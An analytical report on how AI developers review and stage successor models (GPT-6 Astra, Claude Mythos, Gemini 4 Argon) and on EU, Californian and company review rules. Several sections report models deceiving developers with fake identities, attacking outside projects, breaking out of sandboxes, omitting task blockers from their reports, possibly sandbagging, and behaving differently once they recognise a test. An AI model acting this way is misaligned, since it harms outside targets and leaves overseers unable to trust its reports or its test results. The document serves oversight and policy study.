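OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessors was open to dispute. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on the simulated hacking exercises in which Astra had attacked outside software projects. Jackson quotes its finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks "at a higher rate" than earlier OpenAI models. For example, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

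Yet Astra had done better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own test with a forbidden target. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI's test resembled an incident the company had already studied, while the institute's exercises gave the model different opportunities to break rules. A model can learn to avoid one kind of violation and still commit another. Before reusing a test result for a successor, a developer would have to ask how far it applied even to the original model.

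### Successors that improved

A new version can also be much safer than the last. Anthropic tested several of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. It recorded how often each one used credentials or files from outside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results:

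| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 broke out about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5, although its name suggests a small revision. The lower rate is reassuring about the model, but it weakens the inheritance argument, because a developer that carried over the result for Mythos 5 would have greatly overestimated how often Mythos 5.2 breaks out. That mistake would have led to unnecessary precautions, which is safer than wrongly inheriting a good result, because the developer may then leave out precautions it needs.

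GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the biology tests for the High level, but OpenAI kept its biology rating at High. Mowshowitz worried that the model might have done badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Keeping the rating protects against that possibility and adds little burden, because OpenAI already had the safeguards for a High model in place.

### Why a repeated test may tell less

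A developer that repeats a test can compare the new model's score with the old one's. The comparison is valid only if the test measures the same thing both times, which is doubtful when the models differ in how often they recognise that they are being tested.

Suppose two models both misbehave in 20% of situations that seem real to them and never in situations they recognise as tests. If the older model recognises 10% of tests and the newer one recognises 90%, the older model will misbehave in 18% of all tests and the newer one in 2%. The newer model's test score is nine times better, but both models are equally risky for users.

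Models clearly recognize tests more often than they used to. GPT-6 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more than GPT-6 Astra. These signs appear in the models' written reasoning. According to Transformer, Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so the true increase may be larger than the measured one.

OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about grading or monitoring "metagaming". It uses the term "oversight gaming" only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the result. A model may remark that a task looks artificial and still do what it would have done anyway, so counting such remarks shows how many results are in doubt but not how many are wrong.

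A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra might have attacked outside projects because it thought they weren't real and nobody would suffer. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning because the model was uncertain in its reasoning and also attacked targets it had described as real.

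The low rate for Mythos 5.2 raises the same problem. Anthropic found that this model said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. This suspicion could account for some of the apparent improvement. But Opus 5.5 had almost the same low rate in Anthropic's test. If it suspected tests less often, as Anthropic's comparison implies, suspicion is probably not the whole explanation.

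Mowshowitz is more pessimistic about GPT-6.2 Astra. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he thinks a score similar to GPT-6 Astra's means OpenAI is losing ground. That follows if recognising a test mostly suppresses a model's bad behaviour. We don't know that it does in every test, but the possibility is a reason not to treat an unchanged score as proof of unchanged risk.

Developers can replace old tests with new ones that a model is less likely to recognise, but then they have no earlier scores for comparison. OpenAI partly solved this in September by updating some of its alignment tests and running GPT-6 Astra again on the new versions, to give later models a baseline. Retesting an old model adds to the work that inheritance was meant to reduce.

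### Whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same bar

Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI has not published a bar for honesty or for staying within instructions. The thresholds in its framework concern what a model can do. OpenAI uses its judgment to decide whether a model behaves well enough, and outsiders have to infer the standard from its decisions.

GPT-6.2 Astra probably stayed within its instructions better than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra did. GPT-6.1 Astra had been worse at this than its predecessors, whereas OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those in which the model works as an agent.

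The evidence on honesty is less reassuring. In the "Blocker Deception" section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known blockers, meaning obstacles to finishing a task, when it reported on its work. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might report the repair without mentioning a test it could not run. This is less serious than hiding an unauthorized action, but both mislead the user about what happened. OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1 Astra's deception score, so we cannot tell how much more honest GPT-6.2 Astra was.

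OpenAI may also have judged the whole system and not only the model. It said the two GPT-6.2 models had its strongest safeguards yet. Better monitoring could make behaviour that was unacceptable in September acceptable in November, much as Anthropic released Fable 5 because it had better filters, not because the model was less dangerous. If OpenAI reasoned this way, it would have kept the same standard for total risk but lowered its standard for the model's own behaviour.

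Competition could also have lowered OpenAI's standard for release. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models after the cancellation, and a second cancellation would have hurt OpenAI more. There is no direct evidence that competition affected the decision. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the tests it used for GPT-6.2 Astra.

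Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel the release but calls it "incredibly worrying" that the company made the decision alone. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and a competitor might go ahead where OpenAI stopped. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A reader replied that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. That is true of withholding, since nobody was going to force OpenAI to sell GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson's objection applies more to releases such as GPT-6.2 Astra, where an outside body with the unpublished scores could have checked whether the standard had changed. (A later section covers the laws that can require a review.)

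### Use inside the company

A developer's own staff usually start using a model well before the public does. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra, and later the GPT-6.2 models, internally before releasing them. Withholding a model from customers does not end this internal use, so the decision to let staff use a model needs its own review.

OpenAI introduced rules for using its models internally after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. GPT-6 Astra had to pass a set of alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Automatic monitors watched every run in which the model used tools, and could page a person with the power to stop it. OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply with the rules.

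These steps resemble a staged release to the public, with employees in the place of customers. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the whole sequence:

| Stage | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI keeps the model in a closed environment, without live internet access during frontier training |
| Use by staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| Public release | Safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour by the model, at a much larger scale |

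A model needs a new review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also began writing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company has its strongest models continually test the closed environment for weaknesses, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI developed these rules under pressure. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and the pause was still in force when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray reported Jain's statement at the time that safety mattered during internal work as well as after release.

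Withholding a model still reduces risk if staff continue to use it. It keeps the model away from criminals who would look for jailbreaks, and from millions of customers who might connect it to their email, files and bank accounts without watching what it does. Employees are fewer, know more about the model's faults, and work on systems the company controls. If a model oversteps its instructions and hides that it has done so, limiting it to staff greatly reduces the number of people it can harm.

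But withholding a model from sale offers much less protection to outsiders whom the model might attack from within the company. Hugging Face was attacked by agents that OpenAI was testing, not by a customer. Jackson also cites a case in which OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, and the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. Refusing to sell the models would not have prevented either incident.

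A withheld model can still influence its successors, because developers use their best models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. A model that conceals its actions, or quietly does worse work on safety research, could introduce errors that its successor's reviewers would have to find. Amodei's proposed waiting period addresses this problem.

The self-improvement rating matters most at this stage. A High rating means that a model can considerably speed up the work of AI researchers, and OpenAI's own researchers are among those best placed to use it that way. OpenAI's staff were already working with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI described it as the first model at that level that it had released externally, so an unreleased model may have reached the level earlier.

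OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development mainly for models rated Critical. Its newer internal reviews go further by testing a model's behaviour before staff may use it. They also cover the work on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, which OpenAI kept when it cancelled the release. As Jackson observes, the public has to take the company's word that it will do that work without another breach.

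## Gemini 4 Argon and the length of the restricted stage

Google opened Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, to selected cyber defenders on 30 September 2026 and to paying customers on 13 October. The restricted stage lasted 13 days, compared with the nine weeks between Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5. A short stage can be long enough, depending on what the developer needs to find out and how many people use the model during it.

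### How Google staged Argon

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced the model and described it as suited to coding, office work and cyber defence. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google would withhold the model from the public for now.

The first outside users of Argon were members of Google's Fairwind Program, which Google had started on 3 September with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Riley (2026) reports in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that more than 650 organisations had joined by the end of the month. They included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were also among Anthropic's first Glasswing partners. Members and Google staff received a version of Argon without its safeguards against hacking.

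Google DeepMind promises defenders a "critical head start" through its *Fairwind Program*, much as Anthropic did with Glasswing. Google checks an organisation's security history before admitting it. Members may use the models only for defence and research, including simulating authorised attacks and analysing malware. They must limit access to their own security teams and track what each employee does, and they may not share or resell access.

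*Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported on 1 October that wider access would begin with paying API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's top plan, but that Google had not confirmed a date for a general launch. Twelve days later, Google gave both groups access, along with subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan.

Only part of the restriction ended that day. The public version refuses requests for malicious code, and Google did not open the version without these safeguards to everyone. It was also adding hundreds more organisations to Fairwind. The 13 days therefore measure how long the public waited for a model with safeguards.

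### What Google learned in 13 days

In the September announcement, as Riley reports, Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such capabilities "requires a phased approach". Google said it was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development, and was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. Both were tasks to finish more than questions to answer during the restricted stage, and neither indicated how strong the safeguards would have to be.

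Fairwind members could tell Google little about the hacking safeguards because their version didn't have them. They could show whether Argon found real flaws and whether it stayed within its instructions on long jobs. Only testers who attacked the protected version could provide evidence about the safeguards, and Google could have hired them without giving defenders early access. The early access mostly served the defenders, while Google worked on the safeguards in parallel.

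Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) lists the safety results that Google highlighted on 13 October:

- Outside testers got past the biology safeguards on less than 1% of the sub-tasks they tried.
- Argon attempted forbidden shortcuts on 2% of coding benchmarks.
- In a test of indirect prompt injection, 0.7% of attacks succeeded.

Only the biology result directly concerns the misuse safeguards that Google had said it was strengthening. Newsroom America gives no matching figures for 30 September, so its readers can't tell how much the safeguards improved during the restricted stage. Oberoi (2026) also cautioned in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* that Google's safety claims had not yet been confirmed in ordinary use.

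Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers much more, including how Google rates the severity of a jailbreak, how well the safeguards against hacking and chemical and biological harm resist attack, what independent testers did, and whether the model might underperform on purpose. The report groups its assessments by type of risk and describes Fairwind, in about two pages, as one of the protections. This arrangement is more useful for learning how safe the released model is than for learning what changed between the two release dates.

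Google also reported two successes by defenders. Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, used Argon to help find a gap that could have exposed sensitive government data. It also fixed a flaw that exposed a master key and let an outsider become an administrator. Both problems were serious, but we can't tell from two successes how often the model helped or how many of its reports were wrong.

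### Carbon and Neon

Google began releasing the next Gemini 4 model 15 days after Argon's general release. On 28 October, when Gemini 4 Carbon was available only to selected users, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index of model ability, nine points above Argon. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and counted it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

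Carbon therefore started with restricted access, as Argon had. The four models came out over 49 days, about 16 days apart on average. If the first model's restricted stage had lasted as long as the one before Fable 5, it would still have been running when the fourth model came out.

### Comparing the intervals

The main cases so far give these intervals:

| Case | Start | End | Days | Main purpose of the interval |
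|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Smallest size, 14 February 2019 | Full model, 5 November 2019 | 264 | To watch for misuse and let others prepare |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 63 | To let defenders repair software, and to build filters |
| GPT-5.6 | Preview, 26 June 2026 | General release, 9 July 2026 | 13 | To satisfy a government request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Defenders, 30 September 2026 | General release, 13 October 2026 | 13 | To give defenders early access and finish the safeguards |
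| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 75 | None; this is the gap between two general releases |

GPT-2's staged release lasted about 20 times as long as Argon's, but it had four steps, the last of which took 77 days. OpenAI was also publishing weights, which it could not recall, whereas Google can still withdraw Argon. A developer can wait less before a release it can reverse, if it notices problems and acts on them.

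The 75 days between the two Astra models were not a restricted stage. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the 25th day and released its replacement 50 days later. The interval shows how quickly a successor can follow even when the developer abandons a version in between.

The number of days is also a poor measure of how much use a model gets. Glasswing had about 50 organisations for eight weeks and about 200 for the week before Fable 5 came out, or roughly 4,200 organisation-days. If all 650 Fairwind members used Argon for 13 days, the total would be 8,450. That is an upper estimate, since some members had probably not begun, but Argon's stage could have involved more use than Glasswing's, which was nearly five times as long.

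Heavy use helps to find faults that are rare but quick to appear. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000. If 650 organisations each ran ten tasks a day for 13 days, they would complete 84,500 tasks and could expect the fault to occur about eight times, though somebody would still have to notice it.

Other problems take time to find or fix, however many people use the model. Sixty-two days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model did worse work on safety research. The open-source flaws that Anthropic reported took two weeks to patch on average, so a typical flaw found on the first day of Argon's restricted stage might still have been unpatched when the stage ended.

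Amodei proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a model to build the next one, not before selling it. Argon's 13 days are far shorter than that, and the 63 days before Fable 5 just exceed the minimum. Google found that Argon automated some parts of AI research but did not significantly speed up the whole process. If that is right, Argon hardly posed the danger that the proposed wait would address.

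A wait could still have delayed Google's schedule if each of the four models had depended on the one before. Three waits would then have totaled 180 to 270 days, instead of the 49 that Google took. But developers can train several models side by side, as the short gaps suggest Google did, and in that case the wait might not have delayed any of them.

### The case for frequent small releases

OpenAI has long defended releasing models often, a policy it calls iterative deployment. In the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman argued that society should be introduced to increasingly powerful systems gradually, so that nobody has to get everything right on the first try.

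Part of the argument is that frequent releases help people adapt. If models improve steadily over a year, a developer that releases once a year leaves the public up to 12 months behind its best model, then presents schools, employers and security teams with all the changes at once. With monthly releases, the public is never more than a month behind. The strongest model arrives on the same day under either policy, but people who have used the earlier versions are better prepared for it.

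Frequent releases also reveal faults while models are weaker. Testers can't anticipate everything that millions of people will ask. GPT-6 Astra's poorer safety research, for example, came to light only in use. A mistake by a less capable model usually does less harm, and the developer can correct the fault before building something stronger.

Attackers also benefit from earlier access. In the steady-improvement example, monthly releases give everyone new abilities about five and a half months sooner on average. This benefits society only if defenders use the extra time better than attackers do, which is the reason for admitting defenders first.

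Each release also has to be a small step in the capabilities that matter for safety. Carbon took a nine-point lead over Argon within a month, and a general score does not show whether the increase included a new way to attack software. People also adapt at their own speed, so a hospital that needs three months to approve a software update gains little from four models in seven weeks. A developer that releases so often also has less time to study one model's faults before releasing the next.

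The argument therefore supports frequent releases more strongly than it supports short restricted stages. A developer could release a model every month and still restrict each one to selected users for three months. The public would get each model three months late, but each would still be only a small step beyond the last.

### Competition and the length of a stage

Google had strong commercial reasons to hurry. In July its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini 4 had to compete with the best models available at its release, as 9to5Google (2026) reported. By October, Google was trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays and a leadership shake-up at its DeepMind laboratory, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

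Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 eight days before Google announced Argon. In Google's own charts, Argon scored 77.9% on a test of long programming tasks, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 74.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%. Leads this small may not last. Until the end of November, Google sold Argon at half its later price, charging $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol.

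Critics of the race between developers argue that competitive pressure shortens restricted stages regardless of the evidence. A company that waits loses sales it can measure, while the benefit of another month of testing is uncertain and much of it goes to people who are not customers. Once one company shortens its restricted stage, its rivals lose more by keeping theirs long.

Competition pushes companies to release models sooner, but very bad test results can still stop a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference, when a new flagship would have been most useful. Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models in November while it improved its filters. Competition probably matters most when test results are unclear and a manager could reasonably choose either another month of testing or a launch.

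Another possible explanation is that the government's examination determined when Argon's restricted stage ended. GPT-5.6 also spent 13 days in restricted access, and that stage ended after officials approved a wider release. We cannot tell from the length of a stage whether it ended because of evidence, competition or an official decision.

### What would show that a stage ended on evidence

Before the restricted stage began, a developer would have to publish what it wanted to find out and which results would prolong the stage. Otherwise it could decide after seeing the results that they were good enough. If the tests have to stay secret, it can publish a hash of the plan, as Anthropic did for unpatched flaws, and reveal the plan later.

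It would then have to report how many organisations were active during the stage, how many tasks they ran, which faults they found, and which of those it fixed. For a programme like Fairwind, it should include how well the model helped defenders. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google restricted earlier, found 55 confirmed problems in a JavaScript engine, compared with 47 for the ordinary version. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that Google had not published how often the model raised false alarms, how many of its patches maintainers accepted, or whether the patches broke anything else. A restricted stage with hundreds of defenders could supply such figures.

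The developer would also need to run the same safeguard tests at the start and the end, and report how many attempts each involved. If testers make *n* independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% after 100 failed attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. Real attackers learn from one another and change their methods, so the calculation holds only for attacks like those in the test. Google's figure of less than 1% for biology would be easier to judge alongside the number of sub-tasks it is based on.

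*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a useful standard for the final explanation. An outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. To justify ending a restricted stage, the developer would also have to explain why that risk was acceptable on the release date but not when the stage began.

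Outsiders have some reason to want this in writing. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, accuses Google of violating its international safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer could answer such suspicions by letting an independent tester confirm the results, and by later listing the serious faults that emerged in the first weeks of general release. If selected users could have found many of those faults with a little more time, the restricted stage was too short.

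## When laws and company rules require a new review

The main laws and company frameworks don't require a full review of every successor. Most require a new review only when a model has changed significantly, and they largely let the developer decide whether it has. The European Union's rules come closest to a general duty to review, because they specify which changes can require a review and the developer must finish it before release.

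To compare the rules, suppose a developer has reviewed and released a model and prepares a new version three months later. The developer does no new pre-training, the stage that produces the base model, but adds reinforcement learning that uses 10% as much computation as the original's training. It also lets the new version control a web browser, which the original could not do.

### The European Union

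The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across society. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still meet the Act's duties.

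Before selling a model in the EU, a signatory must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It explains the decision to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report, which must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold.

The developer must repeat this process if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". One such ground is a material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or what it has access to. The Code's examples are "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computing power a model uses while it answers). Serious incidents are also grounds, even if they involve another developer's similar model.

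The new version in the example has further post-training and a new tool. If the combined change is material, the developer must complete the process before release. The developer need not repeat the parts of the earlier assessment "that are still appropriate", so the process covers every risk but may require new tests for only some. For example, the developer would have to test whether instructions hidden in web pages can redirect the model, but could probably reuse much of its research on who might misuse a model and how.

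CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, similarly says the review process applies before the release of a new model or a significant update. A large change therefore needs a review whether the developer calls the result version 6.1 or a new generation.

The Code also requires lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points the developer chooses and justifies in advance. The developer might run them after a certain amount of training, before giving more people access, or when adding a tool. If the results are worrying, it must test more widely or repeat the full process.

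Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model qualifies for the lighter treatment described below.

The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to prepare, run and analyse most evaluations. Google released four Gemini 4 models in 49 days, or about 35 business days, so four reviews of that length would have had to overlap. Under the Code, developers should also give outside testers adequate time, and one such tester, Apollo Research, had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

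#### Models similar to ones already shown safe

The Code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must usually have completed the full process with an acceptable result, although models already on the market when the Code appeared can also qualify. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

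A successor then qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The successor scores no higher than the reference model on light, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

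The developer judges these conditions separately for each risk. The version in the example would probably fail them for hacking, because it has a browser and the extra training may have raised its scores. It might still pass for biological weapons if its biology scores had not risen and the browser gave no new help.

A model that qualifies for a particular risk does not need outside testing for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the updates due every six months. If the reference model later turns out to be less safe than the developer thought, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

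The condition on scores depends heavily on which benchmark is used. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so no successor could score higher on that test, however much better it was at hacking. The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude a test that has become too easy, but the developer then has to run the older model on a harder test to compare the two.

#### The Commission's compute test

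The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a rough test for when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties. It does so if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit is 10²⁶. If an outside company had done the extra training in the example, its 10% would be well below that limit.

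The test does not exempt the original developer. The guidelines treat the versions a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. The version in the example is therefore a change to an existing model, and the Code's rules on updates apply.

A compute limit works less well for outside companies that modify a model, because a little training can greatly change how a model behaves. The Middlebury researchers needed few resources to make GPT-2 write extremist propaganda. A company could make a much more powerful open model more dangerous while using far less than one third of the model's original training compute.

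### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

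The Act leaves large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a model is substantially modified, so the developer in the example would apply its own definition. If the new version counted as substantially modified, the developer would have to report the assessments it had made, but the Act does not prescribe particular tests or a passing score. A developer that had relied in good faith on most of its old review could probably say so and still comply.

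California can also penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that the fine can reach $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The risk of a fine may discourage precise promises, because a regulator can easily tell whether a company missed a six-month deadline but will struggle to prove that it failed to test "as appropriate".

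New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to releases in 2026. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought it close to California's law, with similar reporting duties for new and substantially modified models. The federal executive order of June 2026 is voluntary and focuses on hacking ability.

California's law makes companies' own frameworks enforceable. These frameworks predate the California, New York and EU rules, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for those rules.

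### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to a new or updated model that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards report does not address. This includes every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, significant new features that make the old reports unreliable, and small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly more capable. In the example, control of a browser might require new work, but the extra training would require it only if it produced a surprising gain.

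The framework also says that fine-tuned versions of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. That exception can't apply to versions built on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated above High for hacking.

These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, but the company still used the old thresholds to rate Astra in September. On 28 September, the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed an earlier safety check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would apply to the example before the new version existed, but OpenAI was still working out the details.

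Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) schedules reviews mostly by calendar. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Each release comes with a system card, but not its own Risk Report. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis if a newly released model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of serious misbehaviour or automated research.

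Anthropic's policy would let the company wait until the next Risk Report to analyse the version in the example, unless that version was significantly more capable. A series of small capability gains should still lead to a new analysis, because Anthropic compares each new model with models it has already analysed rather than with the latest release.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Adding the browser could count as a meaningful new capability, and the reinforcement learning could make the model perform materially better. Google DeepMind revised the framework in April 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts ten commitments that the revision strengthened and six that it weakened or removed.

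### The numerical triggers that developers dropped

Earlier frameworks were easier to check because several gave numbers. Most used "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with improvements in method, so a more efficient training run counts as a larger one.

| Developer | Earlier trigger for new tests | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four times the effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and other improvements | Risk Reports every three to six months, and an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model |
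| OpenAI | Twice the effective compute | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address |
| Google DeepMind | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| Naver, a South Korean company | Every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold | Separate criteria for context, use and impact |

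The 10% of extra training in the example would probably not have set off any compute triggers, but the three-month rules would have applied because three months had passed since the first release.

Anthropic (2026) says in its version history that it once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that the delay let its staff get better results from the model. In October 2024 it therefore extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests, which can make a model look less capable than it is.

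That explains the longer interval but not why Anthropic later removed the compute trigger. According to Zhu, when Anthropic announced the February 2026 rewrite, it described the new schedule for Risk Reports but did not mention that it had removed the fourfold trigger.

Developers have also removed numbers from capability thresholds. One Google DeepMind threshold used to cover AI that made progress "substantially" faster than in 2020–2024, such as twice as fast. The next version compared progress only with "historical rates". The new wording can apply to more situations, but outsiders can't easily tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

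### What the rules would require for the example

Whether a new review is required depends mostly on whether the developer judges the change to be material. For the company frameworks, "change-only" means the minimum the wording seems to require, and a developer may do more.

| Rule | If the change is material | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Every risk reconsidered before release, reusing earlier work that is still valid | Lighter tests, then an update within six months if it is among the developer's most capable models |
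| Commission's compute test | Nothing further for the original developer | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | A published report on the developer's assessments, but no prescribed review | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | Nothing |
| OpenAI's framework | Change-only review if the old reports no longer apply or the gain is unexpected | Nothing |
| Anthropic's policy | Change-only review if the model is significantly more capable | Nothing until the next Risk Report |
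| Google DeepMind's framework | Change-only review | Nothing |

No rule in the table requires a full review, though the EU process comes closest. If the developer had instead trained a new model from scratch, the EU process and the first assessments at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would apply without anyone having to judge the size of the change. Even then, the developer could reuse research that was not specific to the old model.

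The rules also differ on whether a change in behaviour triggers a new review. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was deceptive and exceeded its instructions. A model can develop these faults without becoming more capable. Only the EU Code's trigger, among those above for public releases, expressly includes a change in how a model tends to behave. OpenAI tested for these faults anyway, which went beyond what its published triggers required.

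### How far the frameworks bind developers

Stelling and colleagues assessed what 12 developers had promised in their frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The researchers scored each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, giving reasons and supporting quotations for each score.

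The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best existing promise on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't only reflect a demanding standard borrowed from older industries. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many frameworks relied on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

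That vagueness makes rules about successors hard to enforce, because an outsider can't check whether a change was "significant" if the company has never said how it would measure that. The scores cover only companies' documents, and a company's actual testing may be more or less careful than its documents promise.

The scores also go out of date. When Stelling and colleagues published their study, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force, with its fourfold and six-month triggers for new evaluations. Anthropic dropped both triggers two or three months later, so the top score belongs to a policy with a firmer rule on evaluation frequency than the current one.

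Zhu measured how well developers report such changes. Zhu collected 43 versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions by seven of those developers. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it, how strongly it bound the company, or what followed from a result. Zhu then checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

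Eight of the 12 revisions came with such an account, and together they contained 392 material changes. The accounts failed to mention 118 of these at all. For another 134, they named the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. The "silent revision rate" is therefore:

- strict: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%
- lenient: 118 / 392 = 30%

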